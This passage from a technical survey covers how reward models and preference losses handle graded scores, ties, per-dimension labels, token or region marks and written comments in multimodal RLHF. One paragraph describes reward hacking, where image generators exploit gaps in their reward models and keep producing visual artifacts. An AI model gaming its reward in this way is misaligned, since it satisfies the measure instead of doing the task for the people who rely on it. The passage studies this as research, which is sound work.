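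The drawback is that squared error treats the numbers as exact. If an annotator types 50 instead of 5 and the current gap is 0, that pair's loss rises from 25 to 2,500. All of these losses also work for DPO, with $h_\theta$ in place of the reward.

Some evidence from text suggests that margins help. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares reward models for role-play conversations. Adding a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss raised the average score over four measures from 63.5% to 64.2%, and from 66.3% to 67.9% when the training data also included general conversations.

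VideoDPO is a multimodal example of a weight outside the loss, but its score gaps come from an automatic function rather than from annotators judging how much better the winning video was. Similarly, Whitfill and Slocum point out that earlier text methods took the strength of each preference from a reward model trained on binary labels. These strengths depend on the same assumptions about annotators' mistakes as the reward model.

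### What a better answer is worth in money

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference by asking annotators to choose the better of two text responses and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Money has a meaningful scale, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a response that scores 5 out of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one that scores 1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that RLHF with the squared-error loss selects the best available model if the payments are accurate, cover every pair of responses, and are proportional to value.

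The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgements from five annotators on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. The team divided the amounts each annotator would pay by their standard deviation to stop people who name large sums from dominating. After this rescaling, one annotator would pay 6.34 to get a full answer to a question about data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The figure for a slightly more informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was 0.13.

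Annotators reported that stating how much they would pay for an improvement took 6% to 10% longer than giving a plain label. That is little extra time if the payments are reliable, but they were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. For some judgements, annotators compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of using money. Only one annotator judged each training example. On a small set that several people judged, annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

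To check the data, Whitfill and Slocum compared how well two policies predicted payments on new pairs. One was trained with ordinary DPO and the other with the squared-error version, which they call cardinal DPO (CDPO). CDPO's squared error was 56% smaller. Part of this advantage is automatic, because CDPO learns the typical size of a payment and DPO doesn't. CDPO could therefore have a smaller error even if the differences between payments were pure noise.

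The first of the three main experiments is more convincing. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall as well as judge the responses to each prompt. DPO and CDPO each chose a blend of the two models, and a choice counted as correct if it leaned towards the model the annotator preferred. With so few prompts, the DPO loss simply favours the model that wins more prompts, and the CDPO loss favours the one with the larger total payments. With developer P's values in the medicine label example, DPO would pick model N and CDPO would pick model M.

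CDPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. They chose differently in only 48 cases, and in those CDPO was correct 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. (These add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the annotator liked both models equally.) Payments therefore changed the decision in about one case in eight and usually improved it. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may exaggerate the effect.

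The second experiment trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated labels. A reward model scored pairs of text responses. CDPO was trained on the difference in scores, and DPO only on which response scored higher. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. Its reward was higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO's after 14,000, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with large score differences. This is close to a best case for graded feedback, because the labels contained no human noise and the reward model that produced them also scored the results.

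The third experiment repeated the training with the human judgements in CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained policy favoured the response that people preferred, measured by $h_\theta$. The last row shows how often its answers beat GPT-4's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult text prompts.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
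| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the important pairs and worse on style, but it didn't get more pairs right overall. The payments were meant to produce this tradeoff. The style result may rest on very few examples, since 66.7% and 55.6% match six and five correct out of nine.

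The other results are also fragile. On all pairs, both policies were only slightly more accurate than chance. Accuracy also depended heavily on $\beta$. When Whitfill and Slocum changed it from 0.1 to 0.01, CDPO's accuracy on all pairs rose to 65.0% and DPO's fell to 50.0%. At 0.25, both fell to 34.0%. CDPO matched or beat DPO at every setting, but its accuracy varied by 31 points, about twice its largest lead over DPO. On tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, the two methods differed by less than half a point.

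All of this work used text. Payments could in principle put a misread chart and a dull piece of music on the same scale, which would help a model that handles many kinds of task. The study doesn't show whether people can make such comparisons consistently.

### Uneven scales and hidden preferences

Two annotators who think equally well of an output may still give it different scores, and a reward model trained by regression will treat those scores as different levels of quality. Lian and colleagues cite VideoScore, an earlier project in which annotators rated videos on a multi-level scale. In one of its trials, agreement between annotators was barely better than chance, with a kappa below 0.1.

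Rescaling each annotator's scores, as Whitfill and Slocum did with payments, can help, but only if the annotators judged similar material. Someone who happened to receive the worst videos should have a low average, and rescaling would erase that difference. Lian and colleagues used a coarser alternative, pass-or-fail marks with detailed guidelines. When five annotators judged the same data both ways, their agreement (kappa) was 0.49 for pass-or-fail marks and 0.35 for comparisons between two videos.

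Scores also tend to lose information when they bunch in the middle. Five grades used equally often carry 2.3 bits per video. This falls to 1.5 bits if 5% of videos get a 1, 10% get a 2, 70% get a 3, 10% get a 4, and 5% get a 5. With that distribution, two randomly chosen videos have the same score 52% of the time.

Equal scores can hide a real preference. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators score videos from 1 to 5 and compare them in pairs. The annotators could still tell apart videos they had scored equally. Reward models can also give equal scores to videos of different quality. In one test by Lian and colleagues, LiFT, a model that outputs a few discrete grades, judged how well videos matched their prompts. It gave so many videos identical grades that it put the better video ahead in fewer than 2% of pairs, far below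 the 50% expected from guessing.

One reply is to predict a probability for each grade instead of a single grade. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this for ratings from 1 to 9. It learns from ordinary preference pairs, by maximizing the probability that the chosen response's rating is higher than the rejected one's:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} p_c(k)\,\big[p_r(1) + \dots + p_r(k-1)\big]$$

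Here $p_c(k)$ and $p_r(k)$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected responses have rating $k$. Suppose there are three ratings, and the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for one response and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for another. Comparing only the most likely ratings gives a tie, since both are 2. However, the average ratings are 2.3 and 1.9, and the first response is more likely to have the higher rating (47%) than the lower one (17%).

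In the paper's tests on text, using the most likely rating instead of averaging lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties. Replacing the probabilistic loss with Bradley–Terry lowered performance by 1.1% to 2.1%.

The formula uses only the order of the ratings, so the steps between them don't have to be equal, for example from 1 to 2 and from 8 to 9. Averaging the ratings does require equal steps. The method also can't recover the size of a difference if the preference pairs didn't record it.

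The paper adds a coarse grade for each response to give the ratings a fixed meaning. Training steers bad responses towards ratings of 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. On role-play conversations, where annotators had graded the responses by hand, adding the grades raised the average score from 68.1% to 70.2%. On general data, where an AI model assigned most of the grades and people made simple corrections, overall performance changed by between -0.3 and +0.7 points. Three coarse grades can therefore help, but the benefit depends on their quality.

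### Scores, pairs and ties in video reward models

Liu and colleagues collected human annotations for 182,000 pairs of videos from 12 generators and used them to compare loss functions for a video reward model. For each pair, annotators chose a winner or declared a tie on visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched the prompt. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* had lacked this kind of human data with ties.

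The team trained one version of the reward model by regression on the 1-to-5 scores, one with plain Bradley–Terry, and one with a loss that includes ties. The third version uses the Rao–Kupper model with $\alpha = \ln 5$, or about 1.6. With this setting, the probability of a tie is 67% for two videos with equal rewards and 19% for two videos whose rewards differ by 3. When annotators declare a tie, the loss is smallest if the two rewards are equal.

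The table shows accuracy on a separate set of human judgements, first for pairs with a winner and then for all pairs, including ties:

| Quality judged | Regression | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 70.2% / 58.4% | 72.6% / 61.2% | 73.4% / 61.5% |
| Visual quality | 73.6% / 54.2% | 77.1% / 52.3% | 76.3% / 60.5% |
| Motion quality | 65.6% / 61.2% | 73.5% / 59.4% | 72.4% / 64.6% |
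| Match to the prompt | 71.0% / 52.6% | 71.6% / 53.1% | 72.1% / 53.6% |

Regression did worst at picking winners, especially on motion, where it was 8 points behind Bradley–Terry. The gap was much smaller when judging how well videos matched the prompt, perhaps because a missing action is easier to grade consistently than a slightly unnatural movement. However, the test consists of comparisons, which favours models trained on comparisons. On an older benchmark of two-second videos, all three versions scored about 71% on pairs with a winner.

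Modelling ties made little difference to how often the reward model picked the winner, but it helped the model recognize ties. On motion, with ties included, plain Bradley–Terry scored 59.4%, compared with 59.1% for random scores and 64.6% for the version that models ties. Random scores do so well because many pairs are ties and the test chooses the most favourable cut-off for calling one. Plain Bradley–Terry often gave tied videos clearly different rewards, so a policy trained on those rewards would learn from differences that no annotator saw. For this reason, *Reward Lightning* adopts the loss with ties, with the same setting.

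The source of the ties matters. Liu and colleagues' annotators marked ties directly, while Lian and colleagues inferred them from pass-or-fail grades. They counted two passing videos as a tie but not two failing ones, because one failing video may be much more distorted than the other. Lian and colleagues' loss treats a tie like an evenly split vote. For a tied pair, the loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and rises to 1.55 when they are 3 points apart.

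To test this choice, Lian and colleagues trained three reward models and used each to train the video generator HunyuanVideo. The reward model that counted failing pairs as ties used the Rao–Kupper loss and 150,000 additional pairs. The last two columns give automatic scores for the generated videos. One measures how realistic the people look, and the other is the motion score from Liu and colleagues' reward model.

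| Reward model | Accuracy | Realism of people | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| No ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Ties between passes and between failures | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| Ties only between passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

For some qualities, "pass" only means that a video is good enough, so one of two passing videos may still be clearly better than the other. Lian and colleagues advise against inferring ties for those qualities.

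The three reward models had nearly the same accuracy, but training with them produced videos that differed much more. Lian and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added a loss that trained the reward model to classify each video as pass or fail. Accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 78.3%, but the average gap between passing and failing videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97, and the motion score after training fell from 0.33 to 0.12. They suggest that classification pushes all passing videos towards one score and all failing videos towards another, which hides the smaller differences that a policy could learn from.

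*Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) likewise found that a pass-or-fail loss and Bradley–Terry differed in accuracy by only 0.2% on average. Lian and colleagues' results suggest that the two losses still aren't interchangeable for training a video generator.

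## Scores for separate qualities and marks on faulty parts

Overall scores of 2 for video A and 1 for video B don't show that A flickers and B omits the drop. Annotators can record such details without writing a comment, either by scoring each quality separately or by marking the faulty parts.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A policy usually trains on one number, so developers have to combine the dimension scores. The common method is a weighted sum:

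$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k(x)\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ for quality $k$, and $w_k(x)$ is the weight of that quality for prompt $x$. The weights add up to 1. They depend on the prompt because people want different things from different videos. The table applies two sets of invented weights to the dog videos, one for each prompt. The videos keep their earlier scores for actions (A 3, B 1) and smoothness (A 1, B 2) under both prompts.

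| Prompt | Weight on actions | Weight on smoothness | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog catches a red ball, then drops it in a bucket" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| "A calm background loop of a dog with a ball" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

With any fixed weights, the same video would win both times.

In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model called VL-MDR to set these weights itself. It judges text responses to prompts with images. The team started with 414,000 preference pairs from seven existing datasets, some labelled by people and some by AI models, and listed 21 dimensions, such as object location, counting and harmful content. Three AI judges picked the three dimensions that mattered most for each prompt. They then chose the better response on each of those dimensions, or a tie, and the better response overall. The team kept a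 pair only if the judges agreed on the dimensions and their overall choice matched the original label, which left 321,000 pairs.

Nobody gave a numerical score at any point. Each training example contains an ordinary preference pair, three dimension names and a better, worse or tie label for each. From these labels, the reward model learns to calculate a score in three steps:

1. It reads the prompt, estimates how relevant each of the 21 dimensions is, and keeps the top three.
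2. It sets the weights of those three dimensions, again from the prompt alone, so both responses face the same weights.
3. It reads the response, gives it a score between 0 and 1 on each dimension, and adds up the weighted scores.

If one response wins on a dimension, the loss is $\max(0,\, 0.3 - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. For a tie, the loss is the squared difference between the two scores, $\Delta^2$. The same rule applies to the overall reward, so training stops widening a gap once it reaches 0.3. The target gap is therefore the same whether the losing response contains a tenfold dosing error or a clumsy caption. The dimension labels record which quality decided a comparison, but not how much the difference matters.

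VL-MDR chose the better response in 73.1% of the pairs on VL-RewardBench, a test for reward models. The best earlier open model with a single score, Skywork-VL-Reward, reached 73.0%. On two other benchmarks, VL-MDR was ahead of all the open reward models in the comparison. To find out what helped, Chen and colleagues trained five versions on the same 200,000 pairs:

| Version | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench |
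|---|---|
| One overall score | 64.6% |
| 7 broad dimensions | 67.1% |
| 21 dimensions, without a preference label for each | 68.7% |
| 21 dimensions with labels, all counted for every prompt | 69.8% |
| 21 dimensions with labels, top three selected | 70.8% |

Using separate dimensions raised accuracy by 6.3 points, but two thirds of that gain remained without the preference labels for individual dimensions. Much of the benefit seems to come from the model's structure and from knowing which dimensions matter for a prompt. Marking those dimensions takes annotators much less work than judging each one.

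A reward model may judge a quality poorly even when that quality is on the list. Three of the 21 dimensions concern safety and ethics, and they made up 9.9% of the tags, but VL-MDR scored only 51.2% on the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench. Another open reward model scored 92.9% there.

### Sixty-four questions about a video

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality of generated images and videos even more finely. Annotators answered 61 yes-or-no questions about each of 48,000 images and 64 about each of 33,000 videos, about five million answers in all. Annotators agreed with each other 89% of the time. The team then trained a model to answer the same questions. Each question has a weight, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes".

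The weights $w$ are fitted to binary preference labels. If $X_c$ and $X_r$ list the answers for the chosen and the rejected video as ones and zeros, the probability of the observed preference is $\sigma\big(w\cdot(X_c - X_r)\big)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward. Because the answers are already known, only the 64 weights have to be fitted, and 1,795 labelled pairs were enough. Most of the annotation effort went into answering questions about the videos rather than comparing them.

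When people preferred one six-second video over another, VisionReward matched their choice 72.1% of the time. The best of the other reward models scored 62.5%, and VideoScore, which rates five dimensions of a video, scored 54.9%. On two-second videos, which contain little motion to judge, VisionReward scored 74.4% and PickScore, a model made for single images, scored 75.4%.

Unlike VL-MDR, VisionReward uses the same weights for every prompt, so a low weight for smoothness also applies to the calm background loop.

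### What the sum leaves out

Combining the separate scores into one total discards much of what the annotators recorded. A total of 1.4 could belong to a video that is fair in every respect or to one that is excellent in one respect and terrible in another. To test how this affects a policy, Xu and colleagues used VisionReward to choose about 5,000 pairs of videos by total score and trained the video generator CogVideoX-5B on them with DPO. In 28% of the pairs, the winner was worse than the loser on at least one dimension.

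Their alternative was to use a pair only if the winner was at least as good on every dimension. The scores in the table come from VisionReward itself:

| CogVideoX-5B | Match to the prompt | Motion | Picture quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.733 | 0.053 | 0.660 | 4.303 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by total | 1.697 | 0.034 | 0.680 | 4.515 |
| DPO, winner at least as good on every dimension | 1.766 | 0.042 | 0.688 | 4.573 |

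Choosing pairs by total score raised the total score but cut the motion score by about a third and made the videos match their prompts less well. The stricter rule fixed the match to the prompt and recovered about half of the drop in the motion score.

The stricter rule would throw out the pair of dog videos, because A is better at actions and B at smoothness. Removing every pair that involves a trade-off keeps the policy from learning bad trade-offs from the data, but also keeps it from learning good ones. Fewer pairs also satisfy the rule as the list of qualities grows. If nine qualities varied independently, one video would be at least as good as the other on all nine in only one pair out of 256. Real qualities tend to rise and fall together, so suitable pairs are more common than that.

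The same loss of detail may explain a disappointing result for VL-MDR. Chen and colleagues used its scores to select preference pairs and trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on them with DPO. On WildVision, the policy's score rose from 54.9 to 68.3, but pairs selected by the single-score Skywork model raised it to 68.2. The two policies were also within 0.3 points of each other on three other tests. DPO trains only on which response was chosen and which was rejected, so it can't use the dimension scores behind the choice.

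Separate labels would have added information to the overall label. Before the final filtering, 36% of pairs had at least one of the three dimensions tied or favouring the response that the overall label did not.

### Qualities missing from the list

A plain binary label has the advantage that it can reflect anything the annotator notices. If a dog in one video has five legs, an annotator can prefer the other video even if nobody anticipated that problem. A form with boxes only for actions and smoothness has nowhere to record it.

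Policies can exploit such gaps. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines reward models for aesthetics, human preference and match to the prompt. Image generators trained on any of them kept producing visual artifacts, so a weighted sum of the three would have had the same gap. Adding a reward for the absence of artifacts reduced the problem, but somebody first had to notice the artifacts, and the new reward covers only that fault.

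A developer can look for missing qualities by collecting an overall label along with the dimension scores. If people repeatedly prefer the video with the lower scores, either the weights are wrong or the list of dimensions is incomplete. In 0.5% of the pairs in Chen and colleagues' data, none of the three dimension labels agreed with the overall label, and those pairs would be a good place to start. A developer can also write new criteria for every prompt, as Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) do in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*.

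### One verdict for two hundred words

A dimension score can show that a description contains a false claim without showing where. Suppose a model describes a photo in 200 words and gets one of them wrong. The log-probability of the description is a sum over its words:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{200} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th word and $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before it. The DPO loss depends only on this total. If the description is the rejected response, DPO therefore pushes down the log-probability of all 200 words equally, and the wrong word receives 0.5% of the blame. The 199 correct words receive the rest. GRPO has the same problem when it assigns one reward to the whole response. Researchers call the task of working out which parts of a response earned its reward credit assignment.

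For *DEEPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination, two annotators marked the hallucinated words and word parts in 600 failed responses about images and videos. The marked parts made up 6.4% of the text on one benchmark and 7.1% on the other. If a penalty were spread equally over all the text, more than 90% of it would fall on text that was not hallucinated.

Binary labels can still work, because ordinary words such as "the" appear in both chosen and rejected responses, and the training updates that raise and lower their probability roughly cancel over many pairs. A hallucinated object appears more often in rejected responses, so the updates that lower its probability add up. The main benefit of marking the faulty word is that the model can learn the same thing from fewer examples.

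### Correcting the words that are wrong

In *RLHF-V*, the best-known test of this idea for multimodal models, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators rewrite only the hallucinated segments of responses to 1,400 prompts with images. The responses came from Muffin, the 13-billion-parameter model that the team wanted to improve. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The team used each corrected response as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

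The team then changed how DPO calculates the log-probability of a response, so that corrected words count for more:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in U}\log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{i\in C}\log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma|C|$$

$U$ is the set of unchanged words, $C$ is the set of corrected words, and $\gamma$ is the weight on each corrected word, which the team set to 5. If annotators correct 10 words of a 200-word description, those words have 5% of the total weight in ordinary DPO and 21% with $\gamma = 5$.

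Yu and colleagues had people check responses to 146 prompts for hallucinations:

| Training of Muffin | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Before | 74.7% |
| Extra training on ordinary image questions only | 65.1% |
| The same, then DPO on corrected pairs | 57.5% |
| The same, with extra weight on corrected words | 55.5% |

Half of the improvement came from the extra training on image questions, which involved no preferences, and most of the rest came from the corrected pairs. Weighting the corrected words, the step that uses the marks directly, lowered the rate by only 2 points, or about three responses.

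The small effect makes sense because plain DPO on a corrected pair already concentrates on the corrected words, even without marks. Up to the first correction, the two responses contain the same words in the same context, so their log-probabilities are identical and cancel in the DPO loss. After the first correction, the context differs slightly, so the log-probabilities of the shared words cancel only approximately.

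Corrections also seem to need less data than comparisons. The team trained the same model on 2,200 binary labels about hallucination from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. The model needed about ten times as many of those labels to reach the hallucination rate it reached with 200 of the team's corrections. At that ratio, corrections are worth collecting unless each one takes more than ten times as long as a comparison. However, the corrections also had the advantage of applying to Muffin's own responses, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of correcting a response from the benefit of training on a model's own mistakes.

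### Marks on images

Annotators can mark a fault in an image, such as a six-fingered hand, more easily than they can repaint it. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) asked people to click on the faulty parts of 18,000 generated images. Each click covers a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. Annotators also clicked on the words of the prompt that the image misrepresented, and scored each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

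Three people annotated each image, and the whole job took about 3,000 hours. Each image took about ten minutes in total, or a little over three minutes per annotator. The team had already chosen points over boxes because points are much faster to draw. Annotators also marked faces and hands more often than necessary, which biased the marks.

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict all of this feedback and used it to improve Muse, an image generator. They had Muse produce eight images for each of about 12,500 prompts, picked the best one if its predicted plausibility was high enough, and trained Muse on the selected images. Six people then compared the old and new versions on 100 new prompts. They preferred the new version in 52% of cases and the old one in 17%, and saw little difference in the rest.

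That experiment used the plausibility score, not the marks. The team used the predicted marks to select faulty regions for Muse to redraw, and showed examples of better images, but left training a generator on the marks to future work. The study is good evidence that a score for one quality can improve a generator, but much weaker evidence on whether the marks justify ten minutes of annotation per image.

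### Preferences for every second of a video

In video, annotators can mark moments instead of regions. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) split pairs of videos into segments of about one second and had annotators choose the better video for each segment. In more than 60% of pairs, each video won at least one segment. A single label for the whole clip would have credited the winner even for the segments it lost.

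Comparing segments makes sense only if the two videos show the same thing at the same time. The team therefore started from a real video, added two different sets of random noise to it, and had the generator remove the noise. The results share their overall motion but differ in details. If $l_f$ is $+1$ when video A wins segment $f$ and $-1$ when B wins it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{f} l_f\,\big[h_f(A) - h_f(B)\big]\Big)$$

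where $h_f$ is the part of DPO's $h_\theta$ that comes from segment $f$. Suppose A wins seconds 1, 2 and 5 of a clip and flickers in seconds 3 and 4. Training then favours A's version of the three good seconds and B's version of the other two.

The matched pairs also help preserve motion. Annotators often prefer the nearly still videos that generators already tend to produce, so DPO on ordinary video labels strengthens that tendency. If both videos in a pair move in the same way, the label can't favour stillness. Matched pairs with one label per clip preserved motion, but picture quality and the match to the prompt were worse than with ordinary DPO. Labelling each segment separately removed that deficit. With a third of the labelled data, the full method produced much better motion than ordinary DPO and equalled it on the other measures. The labelling may have taken more than a third of the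 work, since a five-second clip needs five judgements instead of one.

Shorter segments also made it easier to replace human annotators with AI models. Wu and colleagues found that AI models judged five-second videos poorly but one-second segments well. Training on GPT's segment labels worked nearly as well as training on human labels.

### Locating faults without annotators

Most of the newer methods need no human marks. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) has a language model judge which response is better and weights each word by how much attention the model gave it in making that judgment. *ASTERISM* (2026), which deals with prompts that contain several images, keeps the response fixed and changes the images given to the model. A word gets more credit if it is much more likely with all the images than with the best single image, because such a word depends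 on combining them.

For video, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, used an AI model that answers five yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether the dancer wears sunglasses. The reward is the average log-probability of the desired answers. The team also calculated how strongly a small change in each part of the video would affect each answer, and gave the most influential parts the largest share of the training update. They tested this on the generator HunyuanVideo-1.5, which scored 54.1 on the benchmark VBench-2.0 before training:

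| How the update is shared out | VBench-2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole video | 54.5 |
| By frame | 56.5 |
| By region, smoothed over 7 × 7 patches | 57.1 |
| By region, smoothed over 3 × 3 patches | 57.7 |
| By region, without smoothing | 55.1 |
| As for 3 × 3, but with the locations shuffled | 53.7 |

All six versions used the same questions and the same reward, so this is the clearest evidence that location helps. Sharing credit evenly gained almost nothing, and putting it in the wrong places made results worse. The finest marks didn't work best, because measurements of a single patch's influence are noisy. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new videos 36% of the time and those from the evenly trained version 23% of the time, with ties in the rest.

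These automatic marks show which parts of a video determine the answer to a question, but not whether the video got those parts right. Wang and colleagues' method applies one verdict on the whole video to every question. If video A is better than the others in its group, training reinforces it, and the question about flicker directs that reinforcement to the flickering frames. This would not happen if a human annotator marked the flicker as a fault.

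*BALTO* (2026) addresses the same gap in text. It penalizes hallucinated words, rewards words that state correct facts, and balances the two within each response. For instance, if a response has 10 hallucinated words with a penalty of 1 each and 40 correct ones, each correct word could receive a reward of 0.25. The model then learns which claims to drop without learning to avoid stating facts.

### Faults that have no place

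Video B never shows the dog dropping the ball. No frame contains the mistake, so an annotator has nothing to click on. The fault could lie in the last second or equally in the earlier seconds that left no time for the drop.

When an object was missing from an image, Liang and colleagues had annotators click on its name in the prompt and leave the image unmarked. This records what is missing but not which part of the image should change. The team described absent objects as somewhat ambiguous to label, and its model found only about a third of the words that annotators had marked.

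Wu and colleagues' matched videos both come from the same real clip, so usually either both show the drop or neither does. Segment labels can then teach the generator to draw the drop well, but not to include it. Wang and colleagues' method can include a question about whether the drop happens, and it will find the frames that affect the answer most. But assigning credit to specific frames made almost no difference on the part of VBench-2.0 that measures how well a user can control the video (31.6 with and without it).

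Corrected text has a similar gap, because annotators in RLHF-V repaired false claims, and a description that leaves out half the photo may contain none. As with mDPO, some of the drop in hallucinations could come from the model describing less. Yu and colleagues' results are mixed. After training, Muffin's informativeness score on one benchmark rose from 33.4 to 40.0, but its score for detailed descriptions on another fell from 79.7 to 75.3.

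Omissions are easier to record with a dimension score than with marks. Video B's score of 1 for actions shows that something is missing, and the annotator doesn't have to mark where it should have been. Marks are most useful for flicker, extra fingers and false words, which affect only a small part of the response.

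## Written comments as a training signal

A written comment on a video, such as "Smooth, but add the drop", records a strength, an omission and a remedy. However, DPO requires preference pairs and PPO requires numerical rewards, so developers first have to convert the comment into one of these forms.

### From a comment to a preference pair

Ji and colleagues do this with a method called learning from language feedback. They use the comments in align-anything-200k to train a model that comments on new responses, and then use its comments to make preference pairs:

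1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on prompts $x$, responses $y$ and the comments $c$ written about them. The result is the feedback model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feedback}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim D}\big[\log P_\varphi(c\mid x,y)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of commented responses and $P_\varphi(c\mid x,y)$ is the probability that a feedback model with parameters $\varphi$ writes comment $c$.

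2. Sample a response $y$ from the policy.
3. Have the feedback model write a comment on $y$.
4. Add the suggested improvements to the prompt, and have the policy produce a new response, $y^*$.
5. Make a preference pair with $y^*$ as the chosen response and $y$ as the rejected one.
6. Run DPO on these pairs, or train a reward model on them and run PPO.

Suppose the policy generates video B for the prompt "a dog catches a red ball, then drops it in a bucket". The feedback model writes that the motion is smooth but the drop is missing. With that advice in the prompt, the policy generates a new video, B*, in which the ball lands in the bucket. The training pair is B* over B for the original prompt, without the advice, so the policy has to learn to include the drop unprompted. (This example is hypothetical, because Ji and colleagues didn't test the method on video generation.)

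The comment doesn't enter the DPO loss, so the policy still learns from a binary preference with no strength or reason attached. The comment is used to make a better pair. Videos A and B differ in both actions and smoothness, so a label on them mixes two judgements, while B* and B ideally differ only in the drop. The corrected responses in RLHF-V had the same advantage, but people rewrote them by hand. Here the policy revises its own output, which also works for media that annotators can't easily edit.

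### Larger gains in all 18 comparisons

Ji and colleagues trained five models. LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B answer questions about images, Qwen2-VL-7B about videos and Qwen2-Audio-7B about audio recordings. Chameleon-7B generates images, alone or with text. They trained each model with both DPO and PPO, using the same settings once on the dataset's own preference pairs and once on the same number of comment-based pairs. The table shows the change in score on seven benchmarks.

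| Benchmark and model | Score before | DPO, plain pairs | DPO, comment-based pairs | PPO, plain pairs | PPO, comment-based pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |
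| ImageReward, Chameleon | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| HPS v2, Chameleon | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.52 |
| InterleavedBench, Chameleon | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
| Video-ChatGPT, Qwen2-VL | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| AIR-Bench, Qwen2-Audio | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Comment-based pairs gave a larger gain than plain pairs in all 18 comparisons. Plain pairs lowered the score in three of them: LLaVA-Bench with DPO on the 7B model, InterleavedBench with PPO, and AIR-Bench with PPO.

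The 18 comparisons aren't independent, because they cover only 12 pairs of trained policies, some of which were tested on two benchmarks. If the kind of training data made no difference, the comment-based version would have at most a 1 in 4,096 probability of winning in all 12 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Individual differences are less certain, because LLaVA-Bench has only 90 questions about 30 images, and a lead of 0.03 on Video-ChatGPT's scale of 1 to 5 could easily be noise.

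The trained feedback model was essential. Ji and colleagues compared regenerated responses with the originals, using comments either from the feedback model or from the original model without feedback training. The table shows how often the regenerated response won:

| Task | Comments from the original model | Comments from the feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image to text | 44.8% | 57.8% |
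| Text and audio to text | 47.5% | 64.5% |
| Text and video to text | 39.6% | 63.8% |
| Text to image | 33.4% | 56.9% |
| Text and image to text and image | 41.8% | 67.2% |

Responses regenerated from the original model's comments won less than half of the time on all five tasks. Even the better comments often failed to produce a better response. The method as described always treats the regenerated response as the chosen one, so with a win rate of 57.8%, about 42% of the pairs would have the wrong winner (counting a tie as half a win).

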